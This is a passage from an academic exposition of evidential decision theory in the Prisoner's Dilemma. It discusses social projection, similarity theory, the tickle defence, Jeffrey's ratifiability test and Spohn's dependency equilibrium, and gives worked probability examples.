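The psychologist Joachim Krueger used the same inference to explain why people cooperate. He proposed the explanation in a comment on Colman's *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (2003), which argues that rational choice theory runs into intractable problems when people's decisions interact. In *Methodological individualism in experimental games* (2008), Krueger describes players as initially unsure what others will do. They predict that whichever act they choose, others will probably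 choose it too, and then they choose the act with the higher expected value. The philosopher Jon Elster had compared such reasoning to a tail that believes it can wag the dog. Krueger replies that players treat their acts only as signs of what others will do, and need not believe that they can influence anyone.

This version of the theory is coherent because it uses two conditional probabilities that need not be equal. Krueger's justification for them is weaker. He argues that a person's final choice is by definition more likely to be the majority's choice than the minority's, which is true on average but, as in Sobel's example, need not be true of each act. A player who knows that 90 per cent of people defect also knows that cooperating would put them in the minority.

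*Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Krueger, Ullrich and Chen, 2016) argues that players who can predict only matching outcomes have no reason to defect. But projection usually makes a match only likely, and the uniform prior shows that a likely match may not be enough to justify cooperating.

The constraint on a fixed mirroring probability matters when Krueger applies the theory to the Hi-Lo game. In one version, two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Krueger argues that High is better as long as the probability of a match is above zero. This is correct if that probability is a fixed p, because High is then worth 2p and Low is worth p. But the theory also predicts that most people choose High. A player who accepts this prediction, and thinks that it applies equally to both players, cannot have a fixed p below 1.

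The shared-chance model avoids the inconsistency. If θ is now the chance of choosing High, then High is worth 2(a + 1)/(a + b + 1) and Low is worth (b + 1)/(a + b + 1). High is better when b is less than 2a + 1. Projection therefore supports High, the popular choice, for most priors, but a player who is confident enough that others choose Low should choose Low.

Expecting others to make the same choice as oneself does not always lead to good outcomes. In the volunteer's dilemma that Krueger and his colleagues studied, a volunteer gets 1 whatever the other player does. A player who abstains gets 2 if the other volunteers and nothing otherwise. With a uniform prior, someone who abstains has a 1/3 chance of facing a volunteer, so abstaining is worth 2/3 and EDT recommends volunteering. If both players follow this advice, they get 2 in total, whereas they would get 3 if only one volunteered.

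### Fischer's similarity theory

In Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity, each player estimates a single probability, pₛ, that both will make the same choice, perhaps from signs of shared attitudes or background. The player cooperates if pₛ exceeds the threshold (3/4 for the standard payoffs) derived earlier for the mirroring probability.

If pₛ is a fixed mirroring probability below 1, the usual constraint applies, so a player who thinks both players are equally likely to cooperate must put that probability at 1/2. Fischer allows the two players to perceive different degrees of similarity, but this does not remove the constraint, which applies within each player's own beliefs.

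When players meet repeatedly, Fischer's theory has them estimate pₛ from the proportion of earlier rounds in which their choices matched. This can be misleading. Suppose both players defected in eight of ten rounds, and one player cooperated alone in the ninth and defected alone in the tenth. Their choices matched 80 per cent of the time, so the theory recommends cooperating. But the only time that player cooperated, the other defected, while one of the player's nine defections met cooperation. If these frequencies are a guide to the next round, cooperating is worth 0 to that player and defecting about 1.22.

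The theory could allow different chances of a match after each act. Write α for P(C2|C1) and β for P(D2|D1). Cooperating then has the higher expected utility when

α(R − S) + β(T − P) > T − S.

Dividing both sides by (R − S) + (T − P), which equals (T − S) + (R − P), gives a weighted average of α and β on the left and Fischer's threshold on the right. Fischer's rule therefore agrees with EDT if pₛ is this average. The weights are equal with the standard payoffs, as in Lewis's condition. With the prison terms used earlier, they are 7 for α and 5 for β. But if pₛ is defined this way, it no longer measures similarity alone, because changing the payoffs can change pₛ even if the player's beliefs about the co-player stay the same.

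### The 2012 exchange

Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone defended social projection in a 2012 article that attracted nine commentaries. Colman and Pulford responded with *Problems and pseudo-problems in understanding cooperation in social dilemmas* (2012), a critical review of explanations of cooperation in which they tried to separate real problems from misunderstandings. Colman favours a rival explanation, team reasoning, in which players ask what would be best for the group and then do their part.

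One objection to social projection is that people who choose separately make uncorrelated choices. Krueger and his co-authors accept that the correlation across players is zero once they have chosen. They distinguish it from the correlation that a single player expects, before choosing, between their own act and the co-player's, which can be positive even when the first is zero. Suppose 70 per cent of a population cooperate and pairs form at random. Cooperators and defectors then both have a 0.7 chance of meeting a cooperator. But a player who does not know the 70 per cent figure, and has a uniform prior over the cooperation rate, assigns probability 2/3 to meeting a cooperator after cooperating and 1/3 after defecting.

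This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that evidential players cannot defend their choice by pointing to their earnings, as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem can. In any population where pairs form at random, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators with the standard payoffs. Cooperators can earn more only on average across several populations. Suppose that 90 per cent of people cooperate in one large population and 10 per cent in another of the same size. Over both populations, cooperators earn 1.64 on average and defectors 1.36, because most cooperators live in the first population and most defectors in the second. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. An evidential player who does not know which population they belong to uses the combined averages. A causal decision theorist objects that cooperating does not move a player into a more cooperative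 population.

Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, raise a problem for players who start by treating a co-player's two options as equally likely. In the Hi-Lo game, this assumption makes High worth 1 and Low worth 1/2, so the player should choose High. But if the players' rationality is common knowledge, the co-player can anticipate this and will certainly choose High too, which contradicts the assumption. A similar problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the uniform prior leads evidential players to defect under the standard payoffs. If both know that they share this prior and this rule, each should be certain that the other will defect, so neither can keep giving cooperation a probability of 1/2.

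Krueger had already answered arguments of this type by saying that evidential players only have to regard their own choice as typical, without supposing that others reason as they do. This reply avoids the contradiction, which depends on common knowledge, but it restricts the theory to players who are unsure how their co-players reason. It therefore gives little support to Hofstadter's claim that ideal reasoners who fully understand each other will cooperate.

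Krueger also suspects that team reasoning relies on evidential reasoning, because some of its defenders expect people to join in only if they think others will. This is a reasonable challenge to Robert Sugden's version, which requires such assurance, but it doesn't apply to Michael Bacharach's, in which a player may cooperate even when certain that the co-player will not. With the standard payoffs, the pair gets a total of 3 if one player cooperates alone and 2 if neither does, so a player who judges outcomes by the pair's total payoff will cooperate whatever the co-player does.

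Busemeyer and Pothos (2012), in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the case for projection convincing but thought it left a puzzle about probability unsolved. In some experiments, people who know what the co-player did defect more often than people who do not, whichever act the co-player chose. They argue that this breaks the law of total probability, which requires the rate of defection among people who do not know to lie between the rates for the two possible acts. But the law relates probabilities for people with the same information, and people who know the co-player's choice have more information than those who do not. EDT can explain the pattern without giving up the law, because a player's own act is no longer evidence about the co-player's choice once the player knows that choice.

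### Players who assign different correlations

In the shared-chance model, ρ measures one player's uncertainty, so two players can have different values of ρ even if both have reasoned correctly. Suppose Ann sets a and b to 1/4, and Bob sets them to 1. Both think that cooperation and defection are equally likely. Ann thinks their choices will match with probability 5/6, so she cooperates. Bob thinks they will match with probability 2/3, so he defects. Ann gets nothing and Bob gets 3, though both followed EDT.

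Different evidence can have the same effect. If Bob begins with Ann's prior but has watched one other person play, his correlation is 0.4 and he defects. So a common prior of the kind Aumann assumed would not be enough to make them choose alike. How they see each other could matter too. According to Krueger, people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but are less sure about outsiders. Ann may see Bob as a member of her group while he sees her as an outsider.

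Ann's cooperation depends on her not knowing how Bob will reason. If she knew his prior and his rule for choosing, she could work out that he was going to defect. She would then learn nothing more about his choice from her own, and she would defect too.

Defenders of EDT can reply that CDT also relies on subjective probabilities. In the Hi-Lo game, for example, two causal decision theorists with different forecasts can fail to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, they both defect whatever their forecasts, so disagreement about probabilities can lead only evidential players to choose differently.

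Whether the difference between Ann's and Bob's correlations changes their choices depends on the payoffs. With the million-dollar payoffs, both cooperate, even though Ann's correlation is twice Bob's, because both correlations are far above the threshold of 1/1000. With the standard payoffs, the threshold of 1/2 lies between their correlations, so Ann cooperates and Bob defects.

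## What happens when players predict their own choices

A player who has worked out that EDT recommends cooperating can usually predict that they will cooperate. But even if they have almost ruled out defecting, they still need P(C2|D1), the probability that the co-player cooperates given that the player defects, to compare the two acts.

### A player who is nearly certain to cooperate

In the table, the act credence x rises towards 1, first with the mirroring probability fixed at 0.8 and then with the correlation fixed at 0.6. The last four columns give the probability that the co-player cooperates.

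| Act credence (x) | Fixed p, if the player cooperates | Fixed p, if the player defects | Fixed ρ, if the player cooperates | Fixed ρ, if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.996 | 0.396 |
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9996 | 0.3996 |

With p fixed, the player becomes almost certain of their own cooperation but remains only 80 per cent sure of the co-player's. With ρ fixed, the player becomes almost certain of both, and P(C2|D1) approaches 0.4. Cooperating is then worth nearly 2 and defecting nearly 1.8.

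As x rises, P(C2|D1) is calculated from smaller and smaller probabilities. In the last row, the player defects with a total probability of only 0.001. With ρ fixed, this splits into about 0.0004 that the player defects alone and 0.0006 that both defect. Moving slightly more than 0.0001 from joint defection to lone defection would make defecting the better act. When x reaches 1, defecting has probability zero, so the usual definition of P(C2|D1) gives zero divided by zero.

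### Probabilities given an act that will not happen

One remedy is to treat certainty as the limit of near-certainty. P(C2|D1) is then defined as the limit of its values over a sequence of joint distributions in which the player's chance of defecting is positive but shrinks to zero. If ρ stays fixed, this limit is 1 − ρ. Spohn's dependency equilibrium relies on such limits, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses a similar method to model deliberation about Newcomb's problem.

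Another remedy is to take conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio. The philosopher Karl Popper gave axioms for this approach, and functions that satisfy them are known as Popper measures. For each possible condition, a Popper measure supplies an ordinary probability distribution in which the condition itself has probability 1. A product rule connects these distributions and implies that

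P(C2, D1) = P(C2|D1) × P(D1).

If P(D1) is positive, dividing by it gives the usual ratio. If P(D1) is zero, both sides are zero, so P(C2|D1) can have any value. Liu and Price (2019) point out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had a related idea in 1929. He thought a person could have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite degree of belief in p.

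Both remedies allow P(C2|D1) to have a value when x is 1, but neither determines that value. Call it k, and suppose the player is certain that both will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3k + (1 − k), or 1 + 2k, so EDT favours cooperating if k is below 1/2 and defecting if it is above. Taking a limit does not determine k, because for any k from 0 to 1, some sequence of symmetric distributions approaches certain mutual cooperation while P(C2|D1) approaches k. The law of total probability does not determine k either, because it multiplies k by P(D1), which is zero.

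Two players can have different values of k for understandable reasons. In the shared-chance model, P(C2|D1) is a/(a + b + 1), where a and b act as tallies of cooperators and defectors. As b shrinks to zero, the player becomes certain that both will cooperate, and P(C2|D1) approaches a/(a + 1). This is 0.2 if a is 0.25, and 0.8 if a is 4. A player with the larger tally would regard their own defection as a fluke, while a player with the smaller one would take it as a sign that people like them defect. EDT therefore recommends that the player with the smaller tally cooperate and the other defect, even though both are certain that nobody will defect.

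A player who knows that they follow EDT cannot remain certain of cooperating if k is above 1/2, because they can work out that EDT recommends defecting. If k is below 1/2, EDT recommends cooperating, as they predicted. Whether they can remain certain of cooperating therefore depends on what they believe about defecting, an act they are sure they will not perform.

### Whether deliberating players can predict their acts

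These problems would not arise if players assigned no probabilities to their own acts while choosing. Isaac Levi and Spohn have defended this view, which Levi sums up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi's weak claim is that people must regard each option they are choosing between as a serious possibility, so they cannot be certain which one they will choose. His strong claim is that they should not assign probabilities to their options at all.

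*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) uses a bet to argue for the strong claim. Suppose a player prefers cooperating to defecting, and someone offers them a bet that pays 1 if they cooperate. The player can accept the bet and cooperate, so they lose nothing by paying any price up to 1. If the highest price they would pay measures their probability of cooperating, they must be certain that they will cooperate. According to the weak claim, cooperating is then their only option, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between.

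Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that someone may be willing to do two things together but not each alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Similarly, a player who might not cooperate should not pay 1 for a bet that pays at most 1. Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise, because the player chooses the bet and the act together. But then the price the player accepts shows which act they prefer, not how confident they are of performing it. Rabinowicz accepts that bets cannot measure the probability of an act if offering the bet changes the person's reasons for acting. He concludes from this that probabilities are not always betting rates, not that the person has no probability for the act.

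Spohn also argues more simply that people choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so act probabilities are useless in making a decision. Levi agrees that they are useless, though he does not think having them is incoherent. Rabinowicz suggests that people can use them to avoid wasting time on options they are unlikely to take. Act probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, Death has predicted whether a person will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the predicted city. As the person leans towards one city, Death is more likely to be there, so the other city becomes more attractive.

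The philosopher James Joyce gives act probabilities a larger role. Liu and Price explain that he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. A player who becomes more confident that they will decide to cooperate gains evidence that they will, so while deliberating they may ignore earlier evidence about what they were likely to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) uses this idea to answer Jeffrey's doubts about Newcomb problems. He argues that deliberating people can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations between acts and states, and that the problems are counterexamples to EDT. Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because part of what Joyce calls a belief is what Ramsey would have called an intention.

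Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments against act probabilities, which are the probabilities people assign to their own choices. He points out that if people could not rationally have them, every decision would create gaps in their probabilities, causing problems for the ratio definition of conditional probability, among other things. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies that predictions may still have a different significance for the person making the decision. She compares someone who has kept 30 per cent of their exercise resolutions with someone who has a 30 per cent chance of winning a marathon place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both of them running, but the first person can decide to keep training, while the second cannot decide to win the lottery. A player who has cooperated in 30 per cent of earlier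 games is more like the first person, because their record is evidence about what they will do but they still choose whether to cooperate.

### What the dispute means for the players' other probabilities

Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek believe that players can have act credences, meaning credences about their own choices. If so, the law of total probability still applies, and so does the constraint on a fixed mirroring probability.

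If players have no credences about their own acts, the law gives no value for P(C2). Rabinowicz notes that they cannot get one another way if the co-player's choice depends probabilistically on their own, because P(C2) and the two conditional probabilities would together determine x. So on Levi's view, the player should have no overall forecast of the co-player's choice, but can still have the two conditional probabilities that EDT needs. Levi accepts theories that use these conditional probabilities to evaluate acts without giving the acts probabilities, and they yield the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory. Such a player has no x for a fixed p to restrict.

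This escape is less useful if the player has probabilities for their own act given each of the co-player's acts. As Rabinowicz points out, the four conditional probabilities then determine x, and if all the matching probabilities are 0.8, x is 1/2 after all. Players without credences about their own acts also cannot share the joint distribution that Aumann used to derive correlated equilibrium. An outside observer could have such a distribution, but if both players seemed equally likely to cooperate, the constraint would apply to the observer.

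Even if players have act credences, they may disagree about which other probabilities should change when x does. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, contrasts free updating, which keeps the probabilities of states given acts fixed, as Jeffrey's rigidity requires, with constrained updating, which keeps the probabilities of acts given states fixed. The two ways x could rise to 0.82 in the two-type model are examples of these two kinds of updating. Joyce associates free updating with a libertarian conception of free will and constrained updating with a compatibilist one. He prefers constrained updating for the case he discusses, but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

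### The tickle defence

By the time players choose, they may know so much about themselves that their acts are no longer evidence about anyone else. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that this makes EDT agree with CDT. Suppose a gene causes lung cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is evidence of the gene, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. But the gene affects people's choices only through this desire, so someone who has noticed the desire learns nothing more about the gene by smoking, and EDT allows them to smoke.

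Philosophers call a signal of this kind a tickle. Eells thought that a rational person always has one, because they know their own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out his reasoning. Let K be a common cause of the two players' choices, and let T be a full description of the player's beliefs and desires. The argument then has four steps:

1. K affects the player's act only through T, so P(C1|T, K) = P(C1|T, not K).
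2. Independence works in both directions, so once T is known, the player's act is no evidence about K.
3. The act was evidence about the co-player only because it was evidence about K, so P(C2|C1, T) = P(C2|D1, T).
4. The player knows T, so they should use these probabilities.

Since the two probabilities in step 3 are equal, EDT then favours defecting by 1, just as CDT does.

The defence works against a twin if the players are alike only in their motives. In the two-type model, for example, a player who knows their type learns nothing about the co-player from their own act, so EDT recommends defecting.

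Knowing their own motives does not remove the correlation if the players also share something that those motives do not reveal. Suppose two copies know their motives perfectly, and those motives leave each copy equally likely to cooperate or defect. If unrelated accidents settle each copy's choice, the choices match half the time and EDT recommends defecting. If the same hidden factor influences both choices, they may match 90 per cent of the time. If they do, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so EDT recommends cooperating.

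The problem of zero probabilities returns when copies' motives completely determine their acts. If T guarantees cooperation, a copy who knows T gives defecting a probability of zero. Step 2 then fails, because independence in one direction no longer guarantees independence in the other. If the copy thinks that their twin would also defect if they themselves defected despite T, EDT recommends cooperating. If they think that such a defection would be a lapse of their own and no evidence about the twin, EDT recommends defecting.

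Lewis accepted that the tickle defence succeeds for fully rational people, but thought decision theory should also advise people who cannot tell how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that the purpose of the defence is to compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, not to show how well imperfect people can follow them. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the theories ultimately conflict, but it does not help a player who has to choose without this self-knowledge.

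### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

Jeffrey proposed testing an act using only what a player would believe after deciding on it. The act is ratifiable if the player would then still consider it at least as good as any alternative. If dC1 is the decision to cooperate, cooperating is ratifiable when its expected utility, calculated using P(C2|C1, dC1), is at least as high as that of defecting, calculated using P(C2|D1, dC1).

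Suppose the mirroring probability is 0.8 and the player's decision provides all the evidence about the co-player. After deciding to cooperate, the player assigns a probability of 0.8 to the co-player cooperating, whether or not the player carries out the decision. Cooperating is then worth 1.6, but defecting at the last moment would be worth 2.6, so cooperating is not ratifiable. After deciding to defect, the player assigns a probability of 0.2 to the co-player cooperating. Defecting is then worth 1.4 and cooperating only 0.4, so defecting is ratifiable. Jeffrey could therefore recommend defecting without mentioning causes. Joyce defines a causal version of the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defecting can pass it, because defecting dominates cooperating.

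Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, doubts that rational acts have to be ratifiable. In an example from Eells and William Harper, a reliable predictor has forecast whether a person will choose option Z. Option X pays 5 if the predictor forecast Z and 1 otherwise. In the same two cases, Y pays 2 and 3, and Z pays 4 and 2. Someone who decides on X expects that the predictor did not forecast Z, and so would prefer Y. Someone who decides on Z expects that the predictor did forecast it, and so would prefer X. Only Y is ratifiable. But for someone who starts out 60 per cent confident that the predictor forecast Z, X has the highest causal expected utility, and Armendt thinks they should choose it.

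### Correlated slips

The test recommends defecting only if the player's act provides no evidence beyond what their decision provides. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the act provides further evidence. Each player might slip by deciding to cooperate and then defecting, or the reverse. The players' slips are correlated, although neither causes the other. Armendt points out that the slips do not result from the players' beliefs, desires or deliberation, so knowing all about these does not remove the correlation.

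Suppose that the two decisions always match, that each player slips with probability s, and that the slips have a correlation of σ. After a decision to cooperate,

P(C2|C1, dC1) = 1 − s + σs

P(C2|D1, dC1) = (1 − s)(1 − σ).

The difference between these probabilities is σ. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is therefore ratifiable if σ is at least 1/2, however rare the slips are. If s is 0.01 and σ is 0.8, then after a decision to cooperate, cooperating is worth about 2.0 and defecting about 1.4. Defecting is not ratifiable in this case, because after a decision to defect, cooperating is worth about 1.6 and defecting about 1.0. As s shrinks to zero, P(C2|D1, dC1) approaches 1 − σ. Correlated slips can thus determine how likely the co-player is to cooperate given that the player defects, even when the player is practically certain not to defect.

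Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that players should regard the direction of a slip as random with respect to what the co-player does. Applying a theory of rational choice would be pointless if players believed that their acts would match the co-player's whatever they decided, and Eells and Sober thought it less appropriate the closer players came to believing this. Armendt answers that correlated slips can fall far short of making an act inevitable. The numbers above support him, since a player who slips once in a hundred times nearly always does what they decide, yet the slips reverse the result of Jeffrey's test.

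The example also casts doubt on the test itself. Once a player has decided to cooperate, they have to evaluate defecting by using the prospects of someone who defects by accident. But a player who is thinking of changing their mind wants to know what would happen if they defected on purpose, and correlated slips provide no evidence about that.

### When deliberation leads evidential players to defect

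Eells and Jeffrey assumed that players eventually know their own motives or decisions, but Huttegger objects that they did not explain how deliberation produces this knowledge. He starts from a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a player becomes more confident of choosing whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Huttegger and Skyrms both discuss Newcomb's problem, but the model also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the probability p that the co-player makes the same choice stays at 0.8, cooperating always has the higher expected utility, so the player's probability x of cooperating rises to 1.

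Skyrms considered the case where the correlation instead disappears as the player becomes certain of either act. For example, let ρ equal 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 when x is 1/2 and zero when x is 0 or 1. EDT then favours cooperating only if x is between about 0.19 and 0.81. A player who starts undecided leans further towards cooperating until x reaches 0.81, where both acts have the same expected utility, and stays there. A player who starts below 0.19 becomes certain to defect. Evidential players who know their own leanings therefore do not always end up defecting.

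Huttegger asks why the undecided player should stop deliberating at 0.81, when the correlation is still 1/2 and so there may be more to learn. In his model, P(C2|C1) and P(C2|D1) keep moving towards each other even when the two acts have the same expected utility. The player may lean towards cooperating at first, but once ρ falls below 1/2, defecting has the higher expected utility and x begins to fall, continuing to zero as long as the correlation does not return. The correlation need not vanish for this to happen, though with the million-dollar payoffs it would have to fall below 1/1000.

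Khan shows that this agreement between EDT and CDT does not extend to every decision. In Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same act is better whenever acts and states are independent, so the final choice does not depend on how the correlation disappears. In Khan's version of the Death in Damascus problem, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Once Death's location is independent of the person's choice, staying in Damascus is better only if Death has more than a 45 per cent chance of being in Aleppo. The choice can therefore depend on how the person's probabilities change during deliberation.

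Ramsey had proposed a more general reason for EDT and CDT to agree. He held that people's present choices are never evidence *for them* about the past. If so, EDT recommends defecting against any co-player who has already chosen. Huttegger makes the more limited claim that the correlation disappears for players who act with integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. He admits that people can rationally believe that hidden factors also affect their choices, in which case the correlation may remain high enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation can remain if the predictor knows more about how the player makes decisions than the player does. With a twin, it can remain without such knowledge, because the same hidden factors may affect both players' choices.

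## Equilibrium when every player conditions on their own choice

Two players can share the same beliefs about their choices and still have evidential reasons to act differently. In the earlier example with a mirroring probability of 0.8, cooperating was better for the player, but defecting was better for the co-player, who nonetheless had a 0.74 chance of cooperating. If both players follow EDT and know this about each other, they cannot both accept those probabilities. Spohn's dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution over their choices that they could both accept, because it gives positive probability only to acts with the highest conditional expected utility.

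Spohn first published the idea in 2003. It had occurred to him about two decades earlier, but he had put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He came back to it because of Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known number of rounds. Standard game theory implies that fully rational players with enough common knowledge defect in every round. Spohn thought this refuted the underlying theory of rationality, and he eventually decided to change how that theory treats the one-shot game.

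### Three definitions

Let a be an act that a player takes with positive probability, a′ any alternative to it, and b an act of the co-player. The player's payoff is u(a, b), and the sums below run over all the co-player's acts.

In a Nash equilibrium, the choices are independent, and no alternative does better against the co-player's marginal probabilities:

Σ u(a, b)P(b) ≥ Σ u(a′, b)P(b)

In a correlated equilibrium, the choices may be dependent, and the condition is:

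Σ u(a, b)P(b|a) ≥ Σ u(a′, b)P(b|a)

In a dependency equilibrium, it is:

Σ u(a, b)P(b|a) ≥ Σ u(a′, b)P(b|a′)

Spohn and his co-authors point out that the formulas for correlated and dependency equilibrium differ by a single prime symbol. In a correlated equilibrium, a player evaluates an alternative act using the forecast of the co-player's choice given the act they were going to take. In a dependency equilibrium, they use the forecast given the alternative itself, as EDT requires. Each condition must hold for both players. The players' choices are independent in a Nash equilibrium, so the forecast is the same for every act, and every Nash equilibrium is also both a correlated and a dependency equilibrium.

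For example, suppose that both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each mismatch has probability 1/8. With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates has a 3/4 chance of meeting cooperation and expects 1.5. A player who defects has only a 1/4 chance of meeting cooperation and also expects 1.5, so the distribution is a dependency equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who was going to cooperate would expect 2.5 from defecting if the forecast stayed at 3/4. No correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives cooperation any probability, since defecting gains 1 under any fixed forecast.

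Some correlated equilibria are not dependency equilibria. In the Hi-Lo game, two players get 2 each if both choose High and 1 each if both choose Low. Suppose a public coin toss decides whether both choose High or both choose Low. This is a correlated equilibrium because neither player gains by deviating alone. It is not a dependency equilibrium, because Low has probability 1/2 but is worth only 1, while High is worth 2. An evidential player who had seen the coin land on Low would still choose Low, since they would already know what the co-player will do. Dependency equilibrium therefore suits players who have no such signal before they choose.

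The definition does not require either choice to influence the other. As Spohn argued in 2003, the choices may appear to depend on each other only because they have a common cause.

### The equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma

If every combination of choices has positive probability, both acts must be equally good for each player, since otherwise a player would sometimes take the worse one. Let w be the probability that both cooperate, y that only the player does, z that only the co-player does, and v that both defect. For the player, the two acts are equally good when

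2w/(w + y) = (3z + v)/(z + v).

Multiplying out gives one equation, and the same steps for the co-player give another. Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, use the standard payoffs and obtain these equations:

wz − wv + 3yz + yv = 0

wy − wv + 3yz + zv = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (w − v)(z − y) = 0. So either the two mismatches are equally likely, which makes the players equally likely to cooperate, or mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally likely.

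When the players are equally likely to cooperate, with probability x, Spohn's table gives the joint distribution:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Player defects | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

The top row adds up to x and the bottom row to 1 − x. Dividing the first entry of each row by its total gives

P(C2|C1) = (1 + x)/2

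P(C2|D1) = x/2.

The expected utilities are then

EU(C1) = 2 × (1 + x)/2 = 1 + x

EU(D1) = 3 × x/2 + (1 − x/2) = 1 + x.

The difference between the two conditional probabilities is 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, so the correlation ρ is 1/2 in all these equilibria. The chance of a match is (1 + x)/2 after cooperating and 1 − x/2 after defecting. These are equal only when x is 1/2, where both are 3/4, the threshold for a fixed mirroring probability.

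The model in which players share an unknown chance of cooperating produces the same table when its two parameters, a and b, add up to 1. Players with this prior are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the mixed equilibria describe players whose evidence is just strong enough to offset the gain from defecting. If ρ stays fixed above 1/2, cooperating is always better, and the only equilibrium has both players certain to cooperate. If ρ stays fixed below 1/2, the only equilibrium has both certain to defect.

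When mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally likely, one player can do better than the other. In the most extreme case, three outcomes have probability 1/3 each: both cooperate, both defect, or the player cooperates alone. The player then expects 1 from either act. The co-player expects 2 from either act, because they always get 2 when they cooperate and are equally likely to get 3 or 1 when they defect. The player cooperates with probability 2/3 and the co-player with probability 1/3. Spohn et al. describe the player who is more likely to cooperate as caught in an "unhappy dependence".

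The inequality can go no further, because a player who defects is sure to get at least 1. In any game, a dependency equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff at least as high as the most they can guarantee with a single act. The act that guarantees this amount is worth at least that much whatever the player expects the others to do, and the acts a player takes in equilibrium must be worth at least as much as that act.

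### Equilibria in which an act has probability zero

If both players are certain to cooperate, the usual definition gives P(C2|D1) no value, so the condition for a dependency equilibrium does not apply as it stands. Spohn's official definition therefore uses limits. A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions converges to it and meets two requirements. Every distribution in the sequence must give every combination of acts a positive probability. For each act with positive probability in the limiting distribution, the limit of its conditional expected utility must be at least as high as the limit for any alternative.

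To show that mutual cooperation qualifies as an equilibrium, suppose that both players defect together with probability 1/r, that each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects has probability 1/r², and that both cooperate otherwise. As r grows, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1, so the value of cooperating approaches 2. A player who defects faces a cooperator with probability 1/(r + 1), which approaches zero, so the value of defecting approaches 1.

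The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Players who are certain of mutual cooperation may still put P(C2|D1) above 1/2, and EDT then recommends defecting, even though the joint distribution is the same. So calling mutual cooperation a dependency equilibrium means that evidential players *could* be stably certain of it, given the right beliefs about defecting. Spohn and his co-authors also give an essentially equivalent definition with Popper measures, which makes those beliefs part of the equilibrium.

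### Why better outcomes are also equilibria

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an instance of a general theorem. If p is a dependency equilibrium, then any single outcome (one act for each player) that gives everyone at least as much as they expect from p is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved this in 2003 for two players when p is a Nash equilibrium, and he and his co-authors later extended it to any dependency equilibrium and any number of players.

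The proof mixes the two distributions, giving s probability 1 − 1/r and letting the remaining 1/r follow p. As r grows, a player who does their part in s becomes certain that the others will do theirs. If the player does anything else, the outcome cannot be s, so their forecast of the others must come entirely from p. Since p is an equilibrium, no act is worth more to the player under p than p itself, and p is worth no more to them than s. The player therefore has no reason to deviate from s. If p gives some acts probability zero, the proof needs extra terms that shrink faster than 1/r.

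Aumann's version of Hawk and Dove shows how much difference the theorem makes. Two doves get 6 each, a hawk gets 7 against a dove, who gets 2, and two hawks get nothing. In the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, each player expects 14/3, or about 4.67. In the best correlated equilibrium that treats the players equally, both play dove half the time and exactly one plays hawk the other half, so each expects 5.25. In one dependency equilibrium, both players are certain to play dove, and each gets 6.

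Spohn and his co-authors take the theorem to show that individual rationality can always reach a socially optimal outcome. This requires players to hold particular beliefs about their own deviations. In the proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who considers defecting must believe that the co-player is defecting too. Theorems about repeated games reach similar conclusions because the other players can punish a defector in later rounds. In a single round nobody can punish a defector, so the only deterrent is that defecting is evidence that the co-player is defecting too. The theorem shows that the player's belief about the co-player is coherent, but the player still needs some other reason to hold it.

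### Bad equilibria and the choice among them

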